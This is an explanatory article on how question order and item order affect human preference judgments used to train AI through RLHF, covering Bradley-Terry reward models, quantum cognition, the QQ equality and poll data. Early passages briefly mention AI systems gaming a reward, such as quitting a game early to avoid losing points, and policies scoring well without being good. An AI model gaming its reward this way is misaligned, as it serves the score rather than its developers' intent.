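# Order effects and non-classical probability in human preference judgments for AI training

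## How human comparisons train AI systems, and the probability rules they are assumed to obey

Order effects are changes in people's answers caused by the order in which they encounter questions, items or options. These effects matter for artificial intelligence because developers train many AI systems on human judgments, and the usual statistical treatment of those judgments does not account for order. Some psychologists model order effects with the probability rules of quantum theory, which allow the order of two questions to change the answers. The alternative is classical probability, the rules that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933.

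The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a formula that awards points for good behavior, and the system learns by trial and error to maximize its points. Such a formula is very hard to write for a household robot or a chatbot, and systems exploit the gaps in a bad one, for instance by quitting a game early to avoid losing points. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative in which people's feedback defines the goal and developers refine it as training goes on. The survey traces the modern version to two research groups that independently proposed learning from comparisons in 2011.

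### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the stages of language model training for statisticians. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and tune it on good answers that people wrote. The tuned model then produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and a rater (a person who labels, scores or compares outputs for use as training data) picks the best one. Comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy.

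Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, but the choice alone does not show whether accuracy, length or the note of caution decided it.

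Such a record usually has three entries, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. It does not include which response appeared on the left, what the rater had judged a minute earlier, or which other question the rater had just answered.

From a large set of these records developers fit a reward model, a model that gives each response a single number, its score. They often build it from a language model by removing the final layer, which predicts the next word, and putting in its place a layer that outputs one number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

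P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, and raters are expected to choose A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, so comparisons can be used to estimate only the differences between scores, not their absolute level. Fitting works backwards from the choices to the scores. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the difference that makes this result most probable is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is again about 1. A computer does this for all pairs at once, adjusting the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

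In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version, because a model that changes too much tends to produce responses that score well without being good. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. As Liu and colleagues point out, this method still relies on a hidden score for each response and on the Bradley-Terry link from scores to choices.

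### What the formula takes for granted

Using the Bradley-Terry formula means treating each choice as a noisy measurement of a fixed quantity. In the model described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, each response has a hidden value, the rater perceives that value plus a random error, and the rater picks the response that then looks better. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, this model produces the Bradley-Terry formula.

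This picture depends on several assumptions. First, the score exists before anyone asks for it, and asking does not change it. Psychologists who describe preferences as constructed dispute this, arguing that people form many preferences while answering instead of retrieving them from memory. Second, only the difference between the two scores affects the choice, so the position on the screen, the previous item and any third response have no effect. Third, the errors in separate choices are independent, so a rater's ninth comparison does not influence the tenth. Fourth, all raters share the same scores.

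Researchers know that these assumptions are rough. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state that preferences in practice violate both the assumption that they depend on score differences and the assumption that they are consistent across three or more responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and notes that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends reading the Bradley-Terry model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process."

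The best-developed fix accounts for differences between raters. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score difference by a reliability number for each rater. With a score difference of 1, a rater with reliability 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and a rater with reliability 0.5 only 62% of the time. This handles carelessness well enough, but it cannot represent a rater whose leaning changes with the previous question, because a low reliability only moves every choice closer to 50/50. Averaging over many people does not solve the problem either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score depends on who judged which pairs and how the developers fitted the model.

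### The classical rules

The later cases test five rules. Three are rules of classical probability, and the other two, regularity and transitivity, come from theories of choice that make additional assumptions.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| The joint probability of two events does not depend on their order | As many people find a reply "accurate and polite" as find it "polite and accurate" |
| A conjunction is no likelier than either of its parts | Blond Scandinavians with blue eyes cannot outnumber blond Scandinavians |
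| Law of total probability | If 30% of raters find a reply accurate and recommend it, and 10% find it inaccurate and recommend it, then 40% recommend it |
| Regularity: adding an option cannot raise another option's share | If 60% choose A from A and B, at most 60% choose A from A, B and C |
| Transitivity | If most choices favor A over B and B over C, most favor A over C |

The first three rules follow from how classical probability represents an event, which is as a set. Pothos and Busemeyer (2022), in *Quantum Cognition*, suggest picturing all the possible cases laid out in front of us. "A and B" is the region where two sets overlap. The overlap is the same whichever set we draw first, and it cannot be bigger than either set. The part of B inside A and the part of B outside A together make up the whole of B.

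The law of total probability implies that the overall chance of an action must lie between its lowest and highest chances under the possible circumstances, which is easy to test in an experiment. Pothos and Busemeyer recount a test by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Players cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected and 16% of the time when they knew the opponent had cooperated. When they did not know the opponent's choice, they should therefore have cooperated between 3% and 16% of the time, but they cooperated 37% of the time.

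Regularity follows from the assumption that choices reflect hidden values plus random errors. Whenever A looks best among responses A, B and C, it also looks better than B alone, so adding C cannot make A win more often. This argument fails if adding C changes how people see A and B, because it depends on their values and errors staying the same.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes a strong form of transitivity that fixes the probabilities as well as the order. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by about 1, so A and C differ by about 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi explain cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by arguing that different attributes decide different comparisons, so raters might judge one pair on accuracy and the next on style. But pooled data can contain a cycle even when every rater is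 consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Evidence that individuals are inconsistent therefore has to come from repeated judgments by the same people.

### Question order, item order and position

Writers on human feedback sometimes use "order effect" for three things. One is the question-order effect, a change in answers when the same questions come in a different order. Dzhafarov (2021), in *Contents, Contexts, and Basics of Contextuality*, gives an example from the pandemic: "would you like to take an overseas vacation this summer?" and "are you wary of contracting Covid-19?" People who have just been asked about the virus may be less keen on the vacation.

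An item-order effect occurs when the label a rater gives an item depends on which items came before it in the session. For example, a rater who might have flagged a rude post at the start of the day may let it pass after reading a run of vicious ones. A position effect occurs when a rater's choice between two options depends on which one appears first or on the left.

The distinction matters in practice because showing every pair in both arrangements exposes a position effect but does not address the influence of what the rater read earlier. It also matters in theory, because the rule that joint probability does not depend on order concerns two answers from one person. A position effect involves a single answer, so it cannot violate that rule, although it does contradict the assumption that only the two scores count. The rule does apply to item order when a rater answers "Is this post hateful?"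 about two posts, since these are formally two questions. In a real labeling session, however, dozens of other items may come between the two posts, and the rater may tire or improve with practice. Item-order effects therefore have ordinary explanations that mostly do not apply to back-to-back survey questions.

### What quantum cognition claims

Quantum cognition is a research program in psychology that uses the probability rules of quantum physics to model human judgment. Its proponents hold that people often have no settled answer until someone asks, that giving an answer changes the state of mind that produces the next one, and that some pairs of questions are incompatible, meaning that settling one makes a person less certain about the other. They expect classical probability to hold for compatible questions. Quantum cognition is not a claim that the brain is a quantum device, as Pothos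 and Busemeyer say explicitly. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, add that the quantum description may emerge from an underlying classical system such as a neural network. The program's appeal is that one set of principles covers question order, misjudged conjunctions and results like the Prisoner's Dilemma figures. By Pothos and Busemeyer's own account, its main weakness is that nobody yet knows which conditions make two questions incompatible.

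### Why an order effect does not decide between the theories

A quick argument for the quantum view is that classical probability fails because people's answers depend on the order of the questions, while classical joint probabilities do not. *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter* (2024) calls a version of this "the quintessential argument" for quantum models of cognition. In that version, incompatible questions produce order effects, so the quantum rules suit human behavior better.

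*On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables* (Dzhafarov and Kon, 2017) shows that this argument leaves question order out of the events. The joint probability of "yes to the vacation question, asked first" and "yes to the Covid question, asked second" is the same whichever event we mention first. Reversing the survey produces two different events, "yes to the Covid question, asked first" and "yes to the vacation question, asked second", and Kolmogorov's rules don't require the two joint probabilities to be equal. The two orders are also separate experiments with different respondents, so there is no way to pair one group's answers with the other's. Dzhafarov and Kon apply the same reasoning to the law of total probability. Players who know the opponent's move and players who don't are in different experiments too, so the Prisoner's Dilemma result is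 less damaging to classical probability than it first appears.

However, if the two orders are separate experiments, as this defense holds, classical probability alone predicts nothing about how their results relate. Dzhafarov and Kon accept this. They regard classical probability as abstract mathematics, like logic and set theory, which no observation could contradict. In their view, it yields predictions only when combined with a further theory about people and questions.

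In *Operational Noncommutativity in Sequential Metacognitive Judgments*, Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez (2026) state two assumptions under which order cannot matter. The first is that each person already has a definite answer to every question, and the second is that asking one question does not disturb the answers to the others. Together these imply, for example, that the average answer to a question asked second is the same whichever question came before it. An order effect in such averages shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. They consider it more natural to give up the second and accept that questions disturb people. They call the result "genuine" non-commutativity, which does not by itself mean "quantum", because a classical system can be disturbed too.

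Tull and Ozawa show that a purely classical system can produce the largest possible order effect. Their example is a switch that starts at "yes". Question A reads the switch and leaves it alone, while question B reads it and then flips it. Asking A and then B gives yes and yes, but asking B and then A gives yes and no. They also prove that classical models can never produce an order effect if they leave the mental state undisturbed. Classical models in which answering changes the state can reproduce any set of answers to a sequence of questions, provided that later questions do not influence earlier answers.

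For two yes-or-no questions asked in both orders, the model needs only three states: not yet asked, last answer yes, and last answer no. The probabilities of moving between these states come directly from the data. The model's limitation is that it would have fitted any other result equally well. Each order yields four combinations of answers, whose shares add up to 100%, so the two orders together contain six independent numbers, and the model has exactly six adjustable probabilities to match them.

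A successful fit after the fact is therefore weak evidence for either side. A theory gains support by ruling out results that could have occurred. The projection model, the simplest quantum account of how an answer changes a state of mind, rules out some results because it allows order effects but relates the results of the two orders by an equation with no adjustable numbers. Classical models that make equally definite predictions can be judged by the same standard.

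## The Clinton and Gore poll: the quantum model of question order

On September 6 and 7, 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans "Do you generally think Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy?" and the same question about his vice president, Al Gore. Half heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. The share who answered yes about Clinton was 50% when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, it was 68% when his question came first and 60% when it came second. Gore therefore led Clinton by 18 points on the question people heard first and by 3 points on the question they heard second.

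The pollster David Moore described this result and three others like it in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (2002). The exact percentages mean little because they soon changed. Yukalov and Sornette (2013) point out in *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* that Clinton led Gore by 56% to 47% by October 3 and by 62% to 53% on October 30. But both halves of the September sample answered on the same two days, so a change in the public mood cannot explain the difference between them.

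The full table gives more information than the four percentages. It covers the 447 people in the Clinton-first group and the 432 in the Gore-first group who answered yes or no to both questions.

| Answers | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| No to both | 28.86% | 21.30% |

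Most of the difference is in the top and bottom rows. When Gore came first, the share of people who trusted both men was about 7 points higher, and the share who trusted neither was about 8 points lower. The share who trusted only one hardly changed, as a quantum model of question order predicts.

### The projection model

*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) represents a person's opinion as an arrow of length 1, called the belief vector. Each possible answer is a subspace: a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the arrow's starting point. The paper's simplest example is two-dimensional. "Yes to Clinton" is a horizontal line and "no to Clinton" is a vertical one, at right angles because nobody can give both answers at once. The Gore question has its own pair of perpendicular lines, turned 45 degrees from the Clinton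 pair. A belief vector that lies along "yes to Clinton" is halfway between yes and no on Gore, so a person who is certain about one man is uncertain about the other.

The probability of an answer is the squared length of the belief vector's projection onto the line for that answer. The projection runs from the starting point to the foot of a perpendicular dropped from the vector's tip. In the example, the belief vector's coordinates are .8367 along "yes to Clinton" and .5477 along "no to Clinton". Their squares are .70 and .30, which add up to 1 by Pythagoras's theorem because the vector has length 1. Along the "yes" and "no" lines for Gore, the coordinates are .9789 and −.2043, with squares of .96 and .04. Clinton therefore gets 70% "yes" answers when the question about him comes first, and Gore gets 96% when the question about him comes first.

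Answering a question replaces the belief vector with its projection onto the chosen answer, rescaled to length 1. After a yes to Clinton, the vector therefore lies on the "yes to Clinton" line, and the model predicts the same answer with certainty if the interviewer immediately repeats the question. That line is at 45 degrees to both Gore lines, so the squared projection onto either of them is .50. The same is true after a no to Clinton. The probability of a yes to Gore when he is asked about second is therefore .70 × .50 + .30 × .50 = .50. In the other order, the probability of a yes to Clinton is .96 × .50 + .04 × .50, which is also .50. The model therefore predicts a 26-point gap between Gore and Clinton when each is asked about first (.96 versus .70) and no gap when each is asked about second.

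Wang and Busemeyer chose these numbers to illustrate how a gap can close, not to fit the poll. In their example, each man loses support when the question about him comes second, whereas in the poll Clinton gained support.

No choice of angle would make the flat model fit the poll. On a flat sheet, the angle between the two pairs of lines determines how often a yes follows a yes and a no follows a no, and all four of these probabilities must be equal. In the poll, 92% of those who said yes to Clinton then said yes to Gore, but only 74% of those who said yes to Gore then said yes to Clinton. Among those who first said no, 62% said no again when Clinton came first and 89% did when Gore came first. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015) derived this requirement in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* and found that all six data sets in Wang and Busemeyer's paper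 violate it. They regard the flat figures as "an illustrative toy model".

The full model can have any number of dimensions, and "yes to Clinton" can be a plane or a larger subspace. Two people who both say yes can then end up at different points in that subspace and hold different views of Gore, so the four probabilities no longer have to match. The extra dimensions also add adjustable parameters, which usually makes a model harder to refute.

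Yearsley and Busemeyer (2016), in *Quantum Cognition and Decision Theories*, calculate that on a flat sheet the share saying yes to both questions can differ between the two orders by at most 38.5 points, which happens when the "yes" lines are about 35 degrees apart. The order makes no difference at 0 or 90 degrees. They also show that the effect depends on people's initial beliefs. If a group's belief vectors point equally in all directions, the individual effects cancel and the group shows none. Finding no order effect in pooled ratings therefore does not show that the questions leave individual raters' beliefs unchanged.

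### The QQ equality

One prediction holds in any number of dimensions. Its derivation uses two projection operations, called projectors. A projects onto the subspace for "yes to Clinton", and B projects onto the subspace for "yes to Gore". Projecting twice onto the same subspace is the same as projecting once, so AA = A. Since anyone who does not say yes says no, the projector for "no to Clinton" is 1 − A, where 1 leaves the vector unchanged. The questions are incompatible when AB and BA differ.

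With Clinton first, the chance of two yeses is the squared length of the belief vector after A and then B. This equals the expectation of ABA, the number we get by applying ABA to the belief vector and measuring how far the result reaches along the original vector. The chance of two noes is the expectation of (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A), which multiplies out to 1 − A − B + AB + BA − ABA. Adding the two gives the chance of matching answers:

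ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the chance of matching answers is the same in both orders, as is the chance of different answers. This result is called the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". The short proof is from Tull and Ozawa. Wang and Busemeyer's original proof takes about a page of algebra.

The flat example obeys the rule, because matching answers have a probability of .50 in either order, even though two yeses have a probability of .35 when Clinton comes first and .48 when Gore does. The equation doesn't contain the belief vector, the angle or the number of dimensions, so it has no parameters to adjust. Because the equality holds for each respondent, it also holds for the average of a population, however much its members disagree.

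The proof assumes that each question has exactly two answers and that answering the first question is the only thing that changes the belief vector before the second. Yearsley and Busemeyer studied a simple kind of error in which people sometimes give an answer they do not mean. With such errors, the equality still holds if errors toward yes are as likely as errors toward no, but fails if one direction is more common. Yearsley and Busemeyer could not find a version of the equality for questions with three or more answers, and Yearsley, in *The Quantum Question Equality*, thinks it very unlikely that one exists.

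In the poll, the two shares of different answers are

Clinton first: .0447 + .1767 = .2214

Gore first: .1991 + .0255 = .2246

They differ by 0.3 percentage points. Wang and Busemeyer call this difference q and report it as −.0031.

The match is this close partly by luck. With about 440 people in each group, sampling error alone would typically produce a difference of nearly 3 points, and the poll could not reliably have detected a true difference much smaller than 6. Still, Gore's support fell by more than 9 points among the same respondents, so the quantity the model predicts to be constant did stay steady while others moved. Nobody designed the equation to fit opinion polls, either. Wang and Busemeyer note that Niestegge had derived the same property in 2008 in a study of the axioms of quantum theory.

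Yukalov and Sornette correctly object that the equality does not prove the quantum model, because classical probabilities that ignore order also satisfy it. Tull and Ozawa likewise describe the equality as a partial absence of an order effect. The evidence for the quantum model is that order changes the answers but not this sum. Even so, some classical models also satisfy the equality, and a single poll could satisfy it by chance, so Wang, Busemeyer and colleagues later tested it on about 70 national surveys.

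### Four patterns and a similarity index

Moore sorted order effects by how the share of yes answers to each of two items changes when that item is asked second. In a consistency effect the two shares move closer together, as they did for Clinton and Gore, and in a contrast effect they move further apart. Both shares rise in an additive effect and fall in a subtractive one. Wang and Busemeyer took one Gallup poll of each type and added two laboratory experiments, each with 224 usable participants. The table shows the share of yes answers to each item when it came first and when it came second, excluding people without an opinion. The last column shows q, the difference between the two orders in the share of people who said yes to one item and no to the other. The model predicts that q is zero.

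| Items and pattern | Item A, first → second | Item B, first → second | q, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton (A) and Gore (B): consistency | 53% → 59% | 76% → 67% | −0.3 |
| Gingrich (A) and Dole (B): contrast | 48% → 41% | 69% → 71% | −0.3 |
| White (A) and black (B) racial hostility: additive | 42% → 54% | 46% → 56% | −1.9 |
| Rose (A) and Jackson (B): subtractive | 66% → 54% | 48% → 36% | +15.1 |
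| Racial hostility, laboratory: additive | 31% → 54% | 39% → 54% | +7.6 |
| Affirmative action for minorities (A) and women (B), laboratory: consistency | 53% → 59% | 70% → 64% | +4.3 |

The second row comes from a 1995 poll on the honesty of two Republican leaders, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole. For the racial hostility questions, Gallup asked in 1996 whether only a few, many or almost all white people dislike black people, and whether only a few, many or almost all black people dislike white people. It asked the two questions in both orders.

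Five of the six results are statistically compatible with the predicted value of zero, but they are not equally good evidence. The three political and racial polls come within 2 points of the prediction, with more than 370 people in every group. The laboratory study of racial hostility is off by 7.6 points and still passes, because it had so few participants that only a miss of about 12 points would have counted as a failure.

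The racial hostility questions raise another problem because they had three answers, and the analysis counts "many" and "almost all" together as a yes. In the projection model, answering "many" projects a person's state onto a smaller subspace than answering "many or almost all" would, so the proof of the equality does not cover answers that an analyst merges afterwards. The same problem arises when a rating project collects scores from 1 to 5 and later splits them into good and bad.

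To explain why the patterns differ, Wang and Busemeyer derive a similarity index, θ, from the model. Write C for the change in Clinton's share when he moves from first place to second. Then

C = 2 × P(yes to Gore, then yes to Clinton) − 2θ × √(P(Clinton) × P(Gore))

where P(Clinton) and P(Gore) are the two men's shares when asked first. Every term except θ comes straight from the survey. For Clinton, C is .0533, the chance of two yeses with Gore first is .5625, and the square root is about .638, so θ is .8397. The matching formula for Gore gives .8421. The index runs from −1 to 1, and in the flat example it is the cosine of the angle between the two "yes" lines, or .71 for 45 degrees. A value of .84 means that the two yeses rest on very similar beliefs. This fits Moore's explanation that people saw Clinton and Gore as much alike and brought their answers into line.

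The agreement between .8397 and .8421 restates the QQ equality, so it is not a second success for the model. The gap between the two estimates is q divided by twice that square root, which means the estimates have to agree whenever q is near zero.

The index θ also gives a rule for the four patterns. In this poll, Clinton gains from coming second if θ is below .88, and Gore loses if θ is above .77. The actual value lies between these thresholds, which produces the consistency pattern. If θ is below both thresholds, both items rise, and if it is above both, both fall. But the thresholds and the index come from the same eight percentages as the order effect, so the rule only classifies a result that is already known. Wang and Busemeyer do propose a real prediction for three questions, A, B and C, in which the index for A and B and the index for B and C would together determine the index for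 A and C. This works in the two-dimensional model, which fails on their own data.

Survey researchers usually explain order effects by what people are thinking. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020), a study of 25,640 people in 12 countries, attributes one well-known order effect to a norm of evenhandedness and another to subtraction or perceptual contrast. These explanations give a reason for the direction of a change. In the projection model, the direction depends on the positions of the belief vector and the subspaces, which the researcher has to infer from the answers. Both approaches can be right, since a wish to be evenhanded might put two "yes" subspaces close together.

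### Pete Rose and Joe Jackson

The subtractive poll is the one clear failure. On July 13 and 14, 1999, Gallup asked whether two baseball players, Pete Rose and "Shoeless" Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the sport's Hall of Fame. Many respondents knew little about the cases, so interviewers read out some background on the player before each question. They told respondents that Rose was ineligible because of charges that he had gambled on baseball games, and they mentioned charges that Jackson took money from gamblers to fix the 1919 World Series.

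Each player did worse when his question came second. The two men got different answers from 34.2% of respondents when the Rose question came first, and from 19.1% when the Jackson question did. The difference, q = .15, is more than five times what sampling error would typically produce. It comes mainly from people who would admit Rose and exclude Jackson, who made up 32% of the Rose-first group and 12% of the Jackson-first group.

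Wang and Busemeyer argue that the model should fail here because respondents heard new information before the second question, in addition to answering the first. A respondent in the Rose-first group heard about Rose's gambling, judged Rose, heard about the World Series and then judged Jackson. The other group heard about the World Series first. The two groups therefore started from different belief vectors, and more news changed each vector between the questions. When Wang and Busemeyer force the equality onto these data, the best-fitting model predicts that support falls from 63% to 55% for Rose and from 47% to 39% for Jackson. Both players did lose support, but not by these amounts.

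This explanation is plausible because the proof needs the assumption that the poll violates, and the violation is visible in the questionnaire. But Moore had published the figures a decade earlier, so it was hardly a prediction in the ordinary sense. Nobody ran the same poll without the background sentences to check whether the equality would then hold. Researchers could settle the matter with a simple experiment in which they read both sentences to everyone at the start, then ask the two questions in either order. If Wang and Busemeyer are right, q should fall to about zero.

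*Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016) gives some reason to doubt that the background sentences created a special case. It fits a more general model to both the Clinton and Gore poll and the baseball poll, and the two solutions have a similar structure even though only the first poll comes close to satisfying the equality. However, a model that can reproduce both polls exactly does not explain why the equality held in one and failed in the other.

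### Instructions between rating questions

Many rating forms resemble the baseball poll more than the Clinton and Gore poll. Suppose a form defines accuracy and asks whether a chatbot's reply is accurate, then defines harm and asks whether the reply is harmful. To check for order effects, the developers show half the raters the harm section first. If the harm ratings change, the cause may be that raters had already judged accuracy or that they had read its definition, and comparing the two orders cannot separate these causes. A violation of the QQ equality on such a form would not count against the projection model either, because the form breaks one of the model's assumptions.

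The simplest remedy is to show every rater all the definitions before the first question. If a definition has to stay next to its question, developers can add a third group of raters who read the definition of accuracy, skip the accuracy question and then answer the harm question. Comparing their harm answers with those of raters who answered the accuracy question first isolates the effect of answering. Developers also need to save the question order and the on-screen text with each answer, since the usual comparison records omit both.

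Gallup had 400 people judge the same two politicians in each order. A rating project rarely has that many people judging the same reply, but it does not need them for this test. The equality holds for each person and each reply separately, so it also holds for a total over thousands of replies, as long as raters and replies are randomly assigned to an order. The questions should be yes-or-no from the start.

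Wang and Busemeyer expect order effects mainly when a pair of questions is new or unusual and people have to work out their answers on the spot. People with long experience of the pair may have learned to consider both questions together, which would make the questions compatible. None of the six data sets tests this idea, but a rating project could do so by comparing the order effect in raters' first week on a form with the effect in their tenth. If the idea is right, the effect should shrink with practice.

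## Seventy national surveys: do the data need quantum probability?

The close match in the Clinton and Gore poll could have been luck, so Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the QQ equality on other data in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. They used 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 respondents, and the two laboratory experiments from Wang and Busemeyer's earlier paper.

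Boyer-Kassem and colleagues, who later reused the data, list the questions. The Pew Research Center ran 66 of the surveys between 2001 and 2011. The other four are Gallup polls, three of them the political and racial polls that satisfied the equality earlier and the fourth an older poll on abortion. In 26 of the Pew surveys, interviewers asked whether people approved of the president's performance and whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. In another 15, they asked about the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. The test is still broad, but it covers at most 31 different pairs of questions, because these two pairs account for 41 of the 70 surveys.

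### How closely the equality held

In each survey, a random half of the respondents answered question A before question B, and the other half answered B first. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) plot each survey as a point. The horizontal axis shows the change between the two orders in the share who said yes to A and no to B, and the vertical axis shows the change in the share who said no to A and yes to B. The equality requires these changes to cancel, so if one share rises by 5 percentage points, the other must fall by 5. The points should therefore lie on a line through the origin with a slope of −1.

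The correlation between the two changes was −.82, where −1 would be a perfect match. Sampling error alone also produces a negative correlation, because the more people in a group give one combination of answers, the fewer are left to give the others. But if each of the two combinations made up a fifth of the answers, sampling error would produce a correlation of only about −.25, so it doesn't explain most of the canceling.

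The surveys in which order changed the answers matter most, because any theory that ignores order also predicts the equality. *Mathematical invariants in people's probabilistic reasoning* (Costello and Watts, 2017) reports that most of the 72 data sets showed statistically significant order effects. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues report that at least seven did not.

Small samples make a prediction of zero easier to confirm, as the laboratory study of racial hostility showed. The median data set had 741 respondents, or about 370 in each order. If 30% of them give different answers to the two questions, sampling error alone typically produces a q of more than 3 points, and a survey of this size would usually miss a true violation of 4 points. Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014) says the equality held every time two questions came back to back. At the usual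 5% threshold, three or four of 72 data sets should fail the test by chance even if the equality is exactly true, so a perfect record would be slightly better than the model predicts.

Averaging q over 70 surveys of median size would reduce its typical error to only 0.4 points, but violations in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The plot is better evidence because it compares the changes survey by survey. It supports the equality as a close approximation but doesn't show that it holds exactly.

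Wang and her colleagues left out the baseball poll, where the equality failed, because of its background sentences. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the background could count as part of each question. The poll would then consist of two long questions asked back to back, so the equality should hold. The objection shows that the model needs a clearer rule about what counts as a question, because without one the model's supporters can explain away a failure after seeing it.

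Wang and colleagues also tried some classical alternatives, including anchoring and adjustment models, in which people start from their first answer and adjust it to reach the second. Busemeyer and Wang report that the traditional versions of these models could not account for the order effects in the 70 surveys. Wang and colleagues concluded that the equality was strong evidence for the quantum nature of human judgment and challenged other researchers to find a classical model that produces the equality.

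### Copying and reversing the first answer

In *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments*, Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018) tried to explain such effects with classical repeat-choice models, in which people sometimes repeat their first answer.

A simplified example, which is not one of their own models, illustrates why repetition can produce the equality. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion of Clinton and of Gore, and a share D of people trust one man but not the other. Everyone answers the first question honestly. With probability r, a person then gives the same answer to the second question without thinking about it, and otherwise answers honestly again. Copying always produces matching answers, so the share of different answers is

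(1 − r) × D

This is the same in both orders, so the equality holds exactly under classical probability.

Copying still produces an order effect, because it pulls each man's share toward the other's. Among people who answered yes or no to both questions, 53.5% trusted Clinton when his question came first and 76.2% trusted Gore when his did, a gap of 22.7 points. Clinton should therefore gain r × 22.7 points when his question comes second, and Gore should lose the same amount. Clinton gained 5.3 points, which implies an r of about .235, while Gore lost 9.5, which implies about .42. An intermediate value of .33 predicts each man's share when his question came second to within about 2 points, which is within the poll's sampling error.

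The larger collection of surveys fits this model less well. Copying reduces the share who say "yes to A, no to B" by the same factor in both orders, so order should not affect that share. The same is true of "no to A, yes to B". Every point in Busemeyer and Wang's plot should then differ from zero only by sampling error. The correlation of −.82 indicates that the two shares do change with order, in opposite directions.

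Adding the opposite habit solves this problem. Suppose that, with probability t, a person answers the second question with the reverse of the first answer, perhaps to seem balanced. The share of different answers becomes (1 − r − t) × D + t, which still does not depend on order, but the shares of the two combinations now do. When Clinton comes first, people who say yes to him and then reverse give "yes to Clinton, no to Gore". When Gore comes first, only people who say no to Gore can reach that combination by reversing, and they are fewer than those who say yes to Clinton. The combination is therefore more common when Clinton comes first, and "no to Clinton, yes to Gore" is less common by the same amount.

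The table compares the poll with this model when 33% of people copy, 7% reverse and 60% answer both questions honestly.

| Answers | Clinton first: poll | Clinton first: model | Gore first: poll | Gore first: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 49.0% | 56.3% | 56.4% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 19.7% |
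| No to both | 28.9% | 28.9% | 21.3% | 21.4% |

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the model has five adjustable numbers (r, t and three for the honest opinions) to match six independent results. The equality is therefore the only equation the data must satisfy for the model to fit. But the example shows that a classical model can reproduce the best-known data set in this literature almost perfectly.

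The weak point of the classical repetition model is that people must copy a yes as readily as a no. If they copied 40% of yes answers and 20% of no answers, and nobody reversed, the share of different answers would change by .2 × 22.7, or about 4.5 points, when the order changed. A classical theorist has to assume or explain this symmetry. The projection model implies the equality without that assumption, which is a real but not decisive advantage for the quantum account. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026), which applies the equality to language models, also concludes that satisfying it is consistent with both the projection model and symmetric classical repetition. A violation would rule out only the standard projection model, because more general kinds of quantum measurement can break the equality too.

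### Noisy memories

Costello and Watts start from a broader theory of how people judge probabilities. In their account, people draw a sample of memories, count how many fit the event and sometimes miscount. If each memory has a probability d of being counted wrongly, the average estimate of a true probability P is

(1 − 2d) × P + d

With d = .25, for example, people judge a 10% chance to be 30% on average.

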